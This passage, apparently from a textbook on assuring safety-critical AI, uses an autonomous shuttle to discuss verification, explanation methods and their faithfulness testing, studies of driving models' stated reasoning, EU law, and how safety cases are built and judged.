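Conventional software is often easier to verify than a neural network. One method is model checking, which examines every state that a model of the software can reach. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops to await recovery when it passes a higher one. The shuttle has similar logic for choosing when to drive, crawl or stop. A model checker could look for any sequence of events that releases the brakes after a collision without an authorised person's approval.

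| Component | Suitable method | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for switching between driving, crawling and stopping | Model checking | Whether the model matches the code and covers every relevant event |
| Small learned controller with a few numerical inputs | Complete verification, then closed-loop analysis | Sensor errors and the accuracy of the vehicle model |
| Learned controller whose inputs the designers can round to a grid | Running the network on every grid point, then closed-loop analysis | Whether the coarser inputs reduce performance too much |
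| Detector under small changes in brightness or camera noise | Linear relaxation and branch-and-bound on selected images | People and scenes unlike those images |
| Large image classifier with computing power to spare | Randomised smoothing | Changes larger than the guaranteed size, and answers that are stable but wrong |
| Detector's estimates of distance | Conformal prediction | Changed conditions and rare groups of people |
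| Detector's rate of missed pedestrians | Statistical testing, with a separate guard | Rare cases missing from the tests |

A proof applies only to the exact network that the verifier analysed. Retraining changes the network's weights, so engineers have to run the verifier again before each update. For a controller as small as an ACAS Xu network, this may take only minutes, so they could require it automatically before each software release. By contrast, repeating the 3,000 staged tests of the shuttle's guard would take another 150 days.

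## Choosing and testing explanations

A remote operator deciding whether a stopped shuttle may drive on needs to know why that shuttle stopped. A failure rate or a mathematical proof is of little help with that decision. An explanation is information about why a system produced an output, given to a particular person for a particular purpose, so engineers should start by identifying who needs an explanation and what they need it for.

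| Person | Question | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why does the detector miss people with umbrellas? | The parts of the image that affect its output, compared over many misses |
| Assessor | Does the detector respond to people, or to something that usually appears with them? | Tests that change one feature of the scene at a time |
| Remote operator | Is it safe to let this shuttle drive on? | What triggered the stop, and which areas the sensors cannot see |
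| Investigator | What led to the collision? | The recorded inputs, internal estimates and commands, in order |
| Injured pedestrian | Why did it happen, and who is responsible? | A plain account of the cause, checked by somebody independent |

A developer can spend a week comparing a hundred heat maps, but the operator has about two minutes to decide on each request, so an explanation that takes 30 seconds to read uses a quarter of that time.

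### Readable models, later explanations and transparency

An interpretable model is one that a person can read and follow, such as a short list of rules. An after-the-fact explanation is a separate calculation or text about an unreadable model. Transparency is information about the system as a whole, including its purpose, training data, known failure rates and who is responsible for it. A manufacturer can publish how many people its detector missed in tests without explaining why it missed any of them, and a town choosing between two shuttles may learn more from that figure than from any explanation.

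In March 2022, IEEE, the engineers' professional association, published IEEE 7001, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. According to *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* (IEEE 2022), the standard sets five levels of transparency for each group of stakeholders, from minimally acceptable to stringent. For users, the lower levels concern manuals and training. At higher levels, users can ask why the system has just done something, or what it would do in a hypothetical situation. A town could therefore demand a high level for its operators and a lower one for passengers. A high level means only that the information is available, so somebody still has to check that it is accurate and that people make better decisions with it.

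In its guidance on machine learning in aviation, EASA separates explanations for development from explanations for operation. Developers, certifiers, maintenance staff and accident investigators want detail about a system's inner workings, while pilots and air traffic controllers want information that fits the task in hand. EASA asks that operational explanations be understandable, relevant, valid, timely and at the right level of detail. In an emergency, a real-time explanation may have no benefit, so EASA allows it to come afterwards. It also counts training as an explanation in advance, because a pilot who has learned how a system works can often interpret its behaviour without further help.

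This version of the guidance covers systems that a person fully oversees. EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue, open for comment until 12 August, which extends to systems whose user is remote or absent. The shuttle's operator is remote and would need enough information to override it. If a system has no user during operation, EASA sees no need for operational explanations, though investigators still need records.

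The technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) covers methods of explanation for different groups and ways to evaluate them. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator (ICO), deals with explanations for people affected by automated decisions. It distinguishes between explaining how an organisation governs its AI and explaining what happened in one person's case.

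### How the main methods work

Small readable models need no separate explanation. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) gives the example of a short list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts use.

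Rudin argued that an after-the-fact explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the original model would make the original unnecessary. If it matches in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and nobody knows in advance which these are. Her argument is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as age and previous offences. It would apply well to the rule that chooses the shuttle's speed in poor visibility. It is harder to apply to a pedestrian detector, because a single pixel means nothing and nobody has found a short list of rules that recognises people from a million pixels.

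**Feature attribution** divides a model's output among its inputs. The best-known version, Shapley values, comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a team's winnings among the players. Suppose a small model estimates the chance that somebody on the pavement will step into the road. It uses two facts: whether the person is within a metre of the kerb and whether they are facing the road. When a fact is missing, the engineers average over everybody on the route.

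| Facts supplied | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Near the kerb | 30% |
| Facing the road | 20% |
| Both | 80% |

For a person who is near the kerb and facing the road, the estimate is 70 percentage points above the starting value of 10%. Supplying the kerb first adds 20 points, and supplying it second adds 60. Its Shapley value is the average of the two:

φ(kerb) = ½(30 − 10) + ½(80 − 20) = 40

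In the same way, facing the road adds 10 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its value is 30. The two values add up to the full 70 points.

The answer depends on what the engineers substitute for a missing fact. If they compared this person only with other people who were facing the road, the starting value would be 20%, the kerb would get all 60 remaining points and facing the road would get none. Both results are correct, but they come from different comparisons, and an operator who saw only the numbers could not tell which comparison the engineers had used. The number of combinations also doubles with each extra input, reaching about a million for twenty inputs, so software for larger models estimates the values from a sample.

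**Saliency maps** mark the parts of an image that the output is most sensitive to. The simplest version calculates how much the score for "person" would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, does a similar calculation deeper in the network and produces a coarser map of regions. A bright patch over somebody's legs means that the score depends on that patch, but not necessarily that the network has recognised legs.

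**Counterfactuals** describe a change that would have led to a different output. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a bank's system that declines a loan but would have approved it if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. A separate program could check such statements against the bank's policy and reject any decision whose counterfactual violates the policy. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that counterfactuals can be manipulated. There are also usually several to choose from. The shuttle might have kept its speed if a person had stood half a metre further back, or if it had been noon. A manufacturer would prefer to mention the first.

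**Concept-based methods** search the network's internal activity for patterns that match something people can name, such as a wheel or a face, and measure how much the output depends on them. If the detector's score for wheelchair users depended mostly on wheels, its developers would expect it to miss a user whose wheels were hidden behind a parked car, and could test that. These methods may miss the cause if it lies in a pattern nobody has named.

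**Checkable justifications** can be assessed without knowing how the model reached its output. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that some applications don't need that knowledge, as long as the decision passes an independent check. For example, a plan or a piece of code is good if assured tools confirm that it meets its requirements. Free text is difficult to check in this way. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) therefore trains a driving model to fill in set fields, and uses fixed rules to reward it when the fields agree with the chosen manoeuvre. Fields that agree with the manoeuvre can still be false. "Nobody ahead" is consistent with "continue" even when somebody is ahead, so the shuttle would still need its radar to check whether anyone is there.

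### Testing for faithfulness and stability

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the output. People cannot judge faithfulness just by looking at the explanation. A heat map centred on a tumour will seem right to a radiologist even if the network used something else in the image.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that are still in use. The first replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise them. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Maps from a method called guided backpropagation stayed almost the same however many layers were random, so they could not have explained what the network had learned.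 With some other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible long after the map's values had stopped matching those of the original map. A simple edge detector, which uses neither the network nor its training data, produced strikingly similar pictures.

These tests can produce misleading results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. A method can also pass both tests and still be uninformative for the task it is used for, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). The tests work on object detectors as well as classifiers, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied them to the kind of network that the shuttle uses. Using a larger network does not reliably improve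 poor maps, judging by *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026).

A deletion test is more direct. Engineers cover the parts of an image in the order the map ranks them, highest first, and record how fast the network's confidence falls. In an insertion test, they start from an empty image and restore the parts in the same order. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, used both tests to compare seven methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. The results depended heavily on how they covered the image. The table gives the average confidence during deletion, where a lower figure suggests a more faithful map.

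| Order of deletion | Black patches | Patches left out of the network's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |

With black patches, every method looks about as good as a random order, probably because the network had never encountered black squares in a scan and its confidence collapsed wherever they were placed. Leaving the patches out of the calculation avoids this problem and reveals large differences between the methods. A hospital that ran only the first test would have wrongly concluded that none of the maps meant anything. Looking at the maps would not have helped either, because in the malignant case that Poolpol and colleagues illustrate, all the methods designed to explain a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion. The network classified only 57% of the scans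 correctly, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to a more accurate network, but the warning about testing with black patches should still apply.

Random deletion is a necessary control. *AnswerMap* (2026) recommends removing the region that the map highlights, then a random region of the same size, and comparing how often the answer changes. The shuttle's developers could try this on 1,000 people whom the detector finds. If covering the highlighted 5% of the image makes the detector miss 800 of them, and covering a random 5% makes it miss 60, the highlighted regions matter. If covering a random 5% makes it miss 700, the test mostly measures how sensitive the detector is to patches.

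Even the measures of faithfulness need testing. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) applied several of them to a perfect explanation and to increasingly random ones. Only SURF, the measure the paper itself introduces, gave a perfect score to the perfect explanation and lower scores to the random ones.

Stability is easier to measure. Engineers make a change to the input that is too small to affect the output, then check that the explanation stays much the same. Poolpol and colleagues cite earlier work in which imperceptible changes to the input altered saliency maps. If the map for the shuttle's video jumped from a person's chest to a lamp post between two frames while the detection stayed the same, a developer should trust neither map. Stability alone is little evidence that a map is accurate, since a map that always highlighted the middle of the picture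 would also be perfectly stable.

### Driving models that state their reasons

Some vision-language-action models, a borderline case of narrow AI, produce a sentence such as "slowing for a pedestrian" along with their driving commands. Yu and colleagues describe this as transparency that helps passengers understand the vehicle and feel safer. Since late 2025, several research groups have tested whether the sentence is closely related to the driving.

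In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited four models' own reasoning, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far each model's planned path moved. Because a model may react to any change in wording, they subtracted the effect of paraphrasing the reasoning. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

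Alpamayo-1.5 was the most consistently sensitive to changes in the meaning of its reasoning. When Manalu and colleagues rewrote its stated decision, its path moved by an average of 0.64 metres, about a fifth of the 3.28 metres it moved when they blanked the cameras. In AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the reasoning or replacing it with meaningless filler had about five times as much effect as changing its meaning.

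Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model went the way it had stated, in scenes where it committed itself to left or right.

| Model | Scenes with a stated direction | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, first dataset | 202 | 187 (93%) |
| AutoVLA, second dataset | 74 | 66 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 121 | 59 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 155 | 71 (46%) |

The Alpamayo models went in the direction they had stated no more often than chance. Part of this may come from the measure, which uses only the end of the path. A car that moves left round a parked van and then returns to its lane, or does so on a bend to the right, may finish on the right. Even so, the explanations would not be useful for most purposes, since the typical end points after "left" and "right" were only a centimetre apart for Alpamayo-1.5. This version, which had extra reinforcement learning that Alpamayo-R1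 lacked, was more sensitive to the meaning of its reasoning but no more likely to go where it had stated.

AutoVLA's text usually describes the car's next manoeuvre correctly, but changing the text barely changes the manoeuvre. This is most likely because both come from the same camera images. A passenger could therefore use the text to predict where the car will go, but an investigator could not use it to establish why the car went there.

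In a further test of 425 cases across three models, Manalu and colleagues erased from the camera images the object that the model had given as its reason. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, which is encouraging, but the new path did not always match the new reasoning.

Other studies agree with the main finding. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted contradictory reasons for the same scene, such as emergency braking and aggressive acceleration, and got nearly identical paths whenever the model had its camera images or a record of its recent motion. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, false written information about a vehicle. The model correctly described the vehicle as in a lane going straight ahead, but planned a path that followed the false information. *BLUE* (2026) compared SimLingo, the system in Yu and colleagues' safety case, with and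 without its generated language. The language had no measurable effect on most routes, but it made the driving much better or much worse on a few.

That last result is some evidence that the text is not purely decorative, but models differ enough that each needs its own test. *Language2Drive* (2026) concludes that developers have to verify the explanation and the driving separately. Some developers now reward a model during training when its reasoning and action agree. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that such methods encourage consistency, but that guarantees still come mainly from rule-based software outside the model.

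### What explanations do to people's decisions

A faithful explanation can still fail to help. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this by asking 457 American doctors and other clinicians to diagnose the cause of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some cases came with predictions from a sound AI model, and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one that might, for instance, diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also received heat maps of the X-rays as explanations.

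| AI prediction | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The clinicians were right in 73.0% of cases without AI, and their accuracy fell by eleven percentage points with the biased model. Adding heat maps recovered only about two of those points, a difference that could easily be chance. The heat maps should have been most useful with this model, since they could reveal that it was relying on something irrelevant to the diagnosis, but the clinicians mostly did not use that information.

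People use explanations when checking one is easier than doing the task. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced how often people accepted wrong answers in hard mazes, where following a marked route to see whether it hit a wall took much less effort than finding a route, but not in easy ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when explanations were simpler or correct answers paid more. A heat map on an X-ray is not easier to check in this way, because the clinician still has to diagnose the patient to know whether the highlighted region is the right one.

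Readable models don't solve this problem either, which weakens Rudin's case for using them where a person has to catch errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them from how unusual the flat was.

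The explanations drivers prefer can differ from the ones that keep them safest. *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2015) describes a study of 64 people in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Some drivers heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both and some neither. Drivers preferred to hear only why. Those who heard both drove most safely but liked it less. Those who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly.

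In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) tested how wrong explanations affected 232 people who watched simulated drives. When the explanation contained errors, people trusted the car less and rated its driving as worse, although the driving was identical. That is a sensible reaction to an obvious error, but it also suggests that a manufacturer could raise people's opinion of poor driving by improving the commentary. The study measured opinions, so it does not show whether passengers would have intervened at the right moment.

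A manufacturer that reports only higher trust or satisfaction has not shown that its explanations help. The test should measure how often people accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones, so it has to include some incorrect outputs.

### Whether explanations count as safety evidence

Some engineers want explanations in the safety case because they can show when a system reaches the right answer for the wrong reason. In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. Explanation methods indicated that the networks relied on irrelevant features that happened to differ between the sources of the images, and the networks failed on X-rays from new hospitals. An accuracy score from the original hospitals would not have revealed this reliance. The shuttle's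 detector might likewise have learned to rely on high-visibility jackets to detect people, because people near the depot wear them.

Sceptics reply that an unfaithful explanation is worse than none, because it gives assessors confidence that the evidence doesn't support. In the driving studies, for example, an assessor who read thousands of sensible sentences from Alpamayo-1.5 might conclude that it drove for sensible reasons, even though the direction it stated didn't predict the path it took. Bloomfield and Rushby do list explanations among several ways to reduce the trust that a system places in learned perception, but they base assurance on checks that don't depend on the explanation.

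The sceptics are right that explanations cannot show that a fault is absent. Suppose 1,000 saliency maps all highlight the person and not the jacket. The maps may not reflect what the detector relied on. Even if they do, they cover only 1,000 successful detections, which are too few to show that the shuttle meets its target of five misses in a million.

Explanations are much better at finding faults, because engineers can confirm what they suggest without relying on them any further. If the maps highlight jackets, the developers can film the same people with and without jackets. If the miss rate rises from 1% to 10%, they have found a fault, whether or not the maps were faithful. The developers could have run this test without the maps, but jackets appear in none of the 432 combinations of light, weather and other factors that they had planned to test, and they cannot film every garment.

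Two published positions fit this division of labour. EASA treats assurance of the learning process as a precondition, and regards explanations as impractical without confidence in the system's performance. Habli and colleagues hold that explainability matters for safety only when engineers link it to requirements derived from hazards. "Operators refuse unsafe requests to drive on" is therefore a useful claim, because it addresses the hazard of a shuttle driving over somebody lying in front of it, whereas "The detector is explainable" is not useful because it isn't linked to a hazard.

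### A requirement for the shuttle's remote operator

The shuttle's engineers might write the requirement as follows:

> When a stopped shuttle requests permission to drive on, the operator's screen shall show within one second (1) which component ordered the stop and the measurement that triggered it, (2) live images with every detected object within five metres outlined, and (3) any area within two metres of the shuttle that no working sensor covers. Item 1 shall come from the signal that triggered the stop, not from text generated by a model afterwards.

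The last sentence makes the explanation of the stop faithful by design. If the radar triggered the stop, the screen shows the radar's own reading. The screen does not explain why the detector did or did not outline an object, because no method could produce an explanation that an operator should rely on within two minutes. The third item matters most for a person beneath the bumper, and the operator can check it at a glance.

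The pass criterion concerns the operators' decisions:

> In staged trials, the operators shall refuse all 300 unsafe requests, including 60 in which the screen gives a wrong reason for the stop, and approve at least 285 of 300 safe requests. They shall decide each request within two minutes.

In some of the 60 trials, the screen might attribute the stop to a plastic bag while a dummy's foot is visible at the edge of the picture. These trials repeat the situation in which the clinicians did badly. The minimum for safe requests prevents operators from passing by refusing everything.

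If the trials are independent, 300 refusals without a mistake give 95% confidence that operators would approve fewer than 1% of unsafe requests. For the 60 trials with a wrong reason, the limit is only 5%. If one real request in 10,000 is unsafe, operators receiving 50 requests a day would face about two unsafe ones a year. At a 1% error rate, they would approve one roughly every 55 years. The engineers should spread the trials over all the operators and look at each person's results, since 300 trials with one careful operator would reveal little about the others.

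Operators should also do a separate set of trials with video but no explanation. If they decide just as well, the engineers should remove the explanation, because it takes time to read and may distract operators, as seeing the model's workings distracted the people who priced flats.

The full set of 600 requests takes about 20 hours at two minutes each. Half of them are unsafe, so the operators will be much more alert than during normal work. The trials can show that the screen contains enough information for a good decision, but not that a bored operator will use it. To test that, the company needs to mix occasional staged requests in with the real ones, as suggested earlier.

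### What EU law requires

*Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) identifies the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act as two sources of a right to explanation in EU law.

Since May 2018, the GDPR has given people the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic behind fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of credit. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that providing a complex formula is not enough. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in a form people can understand. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, which is a counterfactual explanation.

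The AI Act requires developers of systems that it classes as high-risk to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and so that people can oversee and override them. These people must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These duties do not yet apply. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

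Under Article 86 of the Act, somebody harmed by a decision that relied on one of the listed high-risk uses of AI has the right to ask the organisation what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article is separate from the postponed duties but depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably have little practical use before December 2027.

The AI Act mostly leaves road vehicles and aircraft to their own safety laws, and requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation on this basis. In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA says that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. The Act therefore gives the shuttle's remote operator no direct right to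 an explanation, and the manufacturer's duties will depend on future rules for approving vehicles.

A pedestrian injured by the shuttle may get more from the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply. If the technology is so complex that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, the injured person may only need to show that one was likely. Shuttles already on the market by that date remain under the 1985 directive, which leaves the injured person to prove the defect.

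## Writing, judging and maintaining the safety case

The shuttle's engineers now have hazard lists, test results, proofs and staged trials, and the town has to decide whether the shuttles may carry passengers. The safety case connects that evidence to the decision. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "The guard fails on fewer than one call in 1,000." Evidence is a record that establishes a fact, such as the results of 3,000 staged calls. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. Here it combines the zero-failure rule with reasons to believe the staged calls resemble real ones.

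A safety case is structured as a tree, with smaller claims supporting larger ones. Many engineers draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, which has standard symbols for claims, arguments, evidence and context. A table or an indented list can show the same content.

### A fragment for the pedestrian detector

AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021, produces the part of the safety case that covers a learned component. Each of its six stages contributes a piece of the argument. Suppose the shuttle's hazard analysis allows the detector to miss one person in 10,000, because a backup sensor catches 19 out of every 20 people the detector misses. That part of the safety case might then look like the following example, which contains one deliberate flaw.

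| Stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Within the operating conditions, the detector meets the safety requirement that the hazard analysis gave it | Descriptions of the route, the shuttle and the detector; the fragment assumes that the hazard analysis is right |
| 2. Requirements | To meet that requirement, it is enough to confirm people by 13.5 metres with at most one failure in 10,000 encounters | Expert review; simulation of a shuttle whose detector only just meets the limit |
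| 3. Data | The images are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Counts for all 432 combinations of conditions; a second set of labels for a sample of images |
| 4. Learning | The network and its training suit the task | Passed internal tests; a development log with the entry "Version 8: added people in dark coats beside bus shelters, because version 7 missed four" |
| 5. Verification | The detector meets the limit in encounters that played no part in its development | Version 8 confirmed everyone in time in 30,000 recorded encounters |
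| 6. Deployment | The detector still meets the limit on the shuttle's own computer and in service | The same test, repeated on that computer; a plan for monitoring |

Only the fifth stage measures the failure rate. By the zero-failure rule, 30,000 encounters without a miss give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. The other stages provide reasons to believe that this limit and these encounters are the right ones, and that the result will hold on real streets.

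The sixth stage repeats the test because a vehicle's computer often needs a compact version of the network. This version stores its weights less precisely, so it may perform worse than the one the engineers tested (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*).

They also recommend that verification data over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as fog combined with low light and a half-hidden sign. Such data is good for finding faults but cannot be used to estimate the failure rate in service, so the shuttle's engineers also need randomly sampled encounters to check the limit.

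### The system-level case above it

The fragment relies on the hazard analysis without justifying it, so another part of the safety case has to do so. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) provides a method for the whole system. Its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The argument splits this into one claim about operation inside the defined operating conditions and another about operation outside them. For the shuttle, the second claim covers snow that starts falling halfway along the route.

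SACE has eight stages. Engineers define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios and write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave to control those scenarios. They then derive safety requirements, justify the design, deal with hazardous failures, cover operation outside the intended context and verify the result. Engineers pass the requirements down from the system to its parts, and the AMLAS fragment joins the tree where the requirements reach a learned component.

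The guidance assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". It covers only work done before the system enters service, although its top claim extends over the system's whole life, so the shuttle's operator has to supply the argument about maintenance, monitoring and updates.

### How an assessor can judge the fragment

An independent assessor could work through five questions:

1. **Is the top claim tied to the operating conditions?** Compare the claim with the list of conditions, then with the evidence. If the shuttles run after dark, the 30,000 encounters must include a realistic share of night-time ones.
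2. **Does each step follow?** Assume that all the evidence is correct and try to describe a case in which the claim is still false.
3. **What would defeat it?** Write down specific reasons why a claim might be wrong, and ask the engineers to answer each one.
4. **Is the evidence independent?** Trace every result back to the people who produced it, the date and the data they used.
5. **What is left out?** Ask for every test run, including the failures, and for a list of hazards that no claim covers.

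The worked example by Paterson and colleagues shows why the second question matters. Their object detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. They translate this and two other requirements into a single target for developers, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. A detector that found only 92% of the signs, with no false alarms, could score 0.92 and pass. The paper does require developers to justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies the original requirements, and an assessor should insist on seeing that justification.

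The fourth question exposes the flaw in the shuttle's fragment. According to the development log, version 7 missed four people in dark coats, so the assessor asks which test revealed this. The internal test results contain no such misses, but the verification log records them in an earlier run of version 7 on the same 30,000 encounters. Somebody had passed the four recordings to the developers, who added similar images to the training data and sent version 8 back for the same test. The encounters had therefore influenced the development of version 8, so the claim at stage 5 is false.

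Developers who see the verification data can undermine the test without meaning to cheat, because good developers want to fix the mistakes they know about. Hawkins and colleagues explain that developers can always find a model that avoids the failure in one particular image without making it robust to the whole class of failures. They therefore require that developers have no access to the verification data, and they suggest using separate teams, or even separate organisations, for developing and verifying critical components.

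Version 7 missed four times in 30,000 encounters, which gives 95% confidence only that its miss rate was below about three in 10,000. Version 8 is probably better, but the engineers have no independent measurement of it. If its true miss rate were three in 10,000, the fleet would hit 1.2 people a year even with the backup, three times the 0.4 that the target allows. To measure version 8, the engineers need 30,000 new encounters, which would take all 20 shuttles four and a half months to record with attendants aboard. A team might understandably reuse the old encounters to avoid that effort.

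### Paperwork and the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, recalls that the aircraft had a safety case and that it was useless. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced it to the manufacturer. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's base took no part in writing it, and very few knew that it existed. About 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been closed off or properly mitigated, yet the customer signed off the case during a slide presentation.

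*The Nimrod Review*, his report, blamed a widespread belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In passages quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he says this belief turned the safety case into a tick-box exercise and lost the best opportunity to prevent the accident. The belief is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to read information as support for what one already thinks. The shuttle's engineers will face the same temptation after a first year without a collision.

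Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. They were too long, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and went to auditors who checked the process but not the substance. Much of this was already known. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which reported in 2001, had heard a former railway inspector complain that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

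Even so, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would start from the risks instead of assuming safety. He also wanted them to be short, written in-house and shaped by the people who operate and maintain the equipment. The shuttle's attendants, for example, may know that passengers at one stop wait in the road because the pavement floods. The MAA's *MASSC*, the British military's manual on safety cases for aircraft, now has a chapter on the pitfalls that the Nimrod case illustrates.

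### Searching for reasons to say no

In Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield, Rushby and others have developed, the safety case itself should address confirmation bias. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, accept that human judgement is fallible and consider vigorous, sceptical debate the best defence. To organise that debate, reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim or a step in the argument may be wrong. They record each one in the safety case, much as engineers record hazards in a log. The engineers must then show that the defeater is mistaken, or change the system or the argument. Reviewers may also write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. A case passes only when every defeater has an answer or is openly listed as a small remaining risk.

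One defeater for the shuttle concerns how the engineers found 30,000 encounters in thousands of hours of video. If they ran the detector over the recordings and counted the people it found, they left out anybody it missed, so even a detector that missed most people would get a perfect score. The engineers can answer this defeater by showing that human viewers or a lidar picked out the encounters.

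Assurance 2.0 also measures how well evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. A simple measure is the ratio

P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false).

If the detector misses one person in a million, the chance of no misses in 30,000 encounters is 97%. If it misses one in 10,000, the chance is 5%. The ratio of these chances is about 19, so a clean result is good evidence for the lower miss rate. If the detector itself selected the encounters, a clean result was certain in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the result is worthless as evidence, however many encounters there were. The ratio for version 8's second attempt at a familiar test is unknown, but it is closer to 1 than to 19.

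This reply to Haddon-Cave's criticism has two weaknesses. A team that believes in its product may record only the doubts it can already answer, so outsiders and operating staff need to contribute some too. Recording every doubt and its answer also makes the safety case longer, whereas Haddon-Cave wanted it shorter. To limit its length, the safety case can state the methods and refer to the details elsewhere, as Lord Cullen suggested in 2001. The town's decision-makers might read ten pages covering the main risks and the unanswered doubts, while the assessor reads everything.

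### Whether safety cases make systems safer

There is little evidence that safety cases are effective. Sujan et al. (2016), reviewing their use across industries, cite two studies from 2011 that found a lack of evidence for their effectiveness as a tool of regulatory oversight. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists further criticisms by researchers and practitioners, including that guidance on how to build an argument is poor and that uncertainty is difficult to express. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) still describes the standard of practice as mixed, with many safety cases not used effectively.

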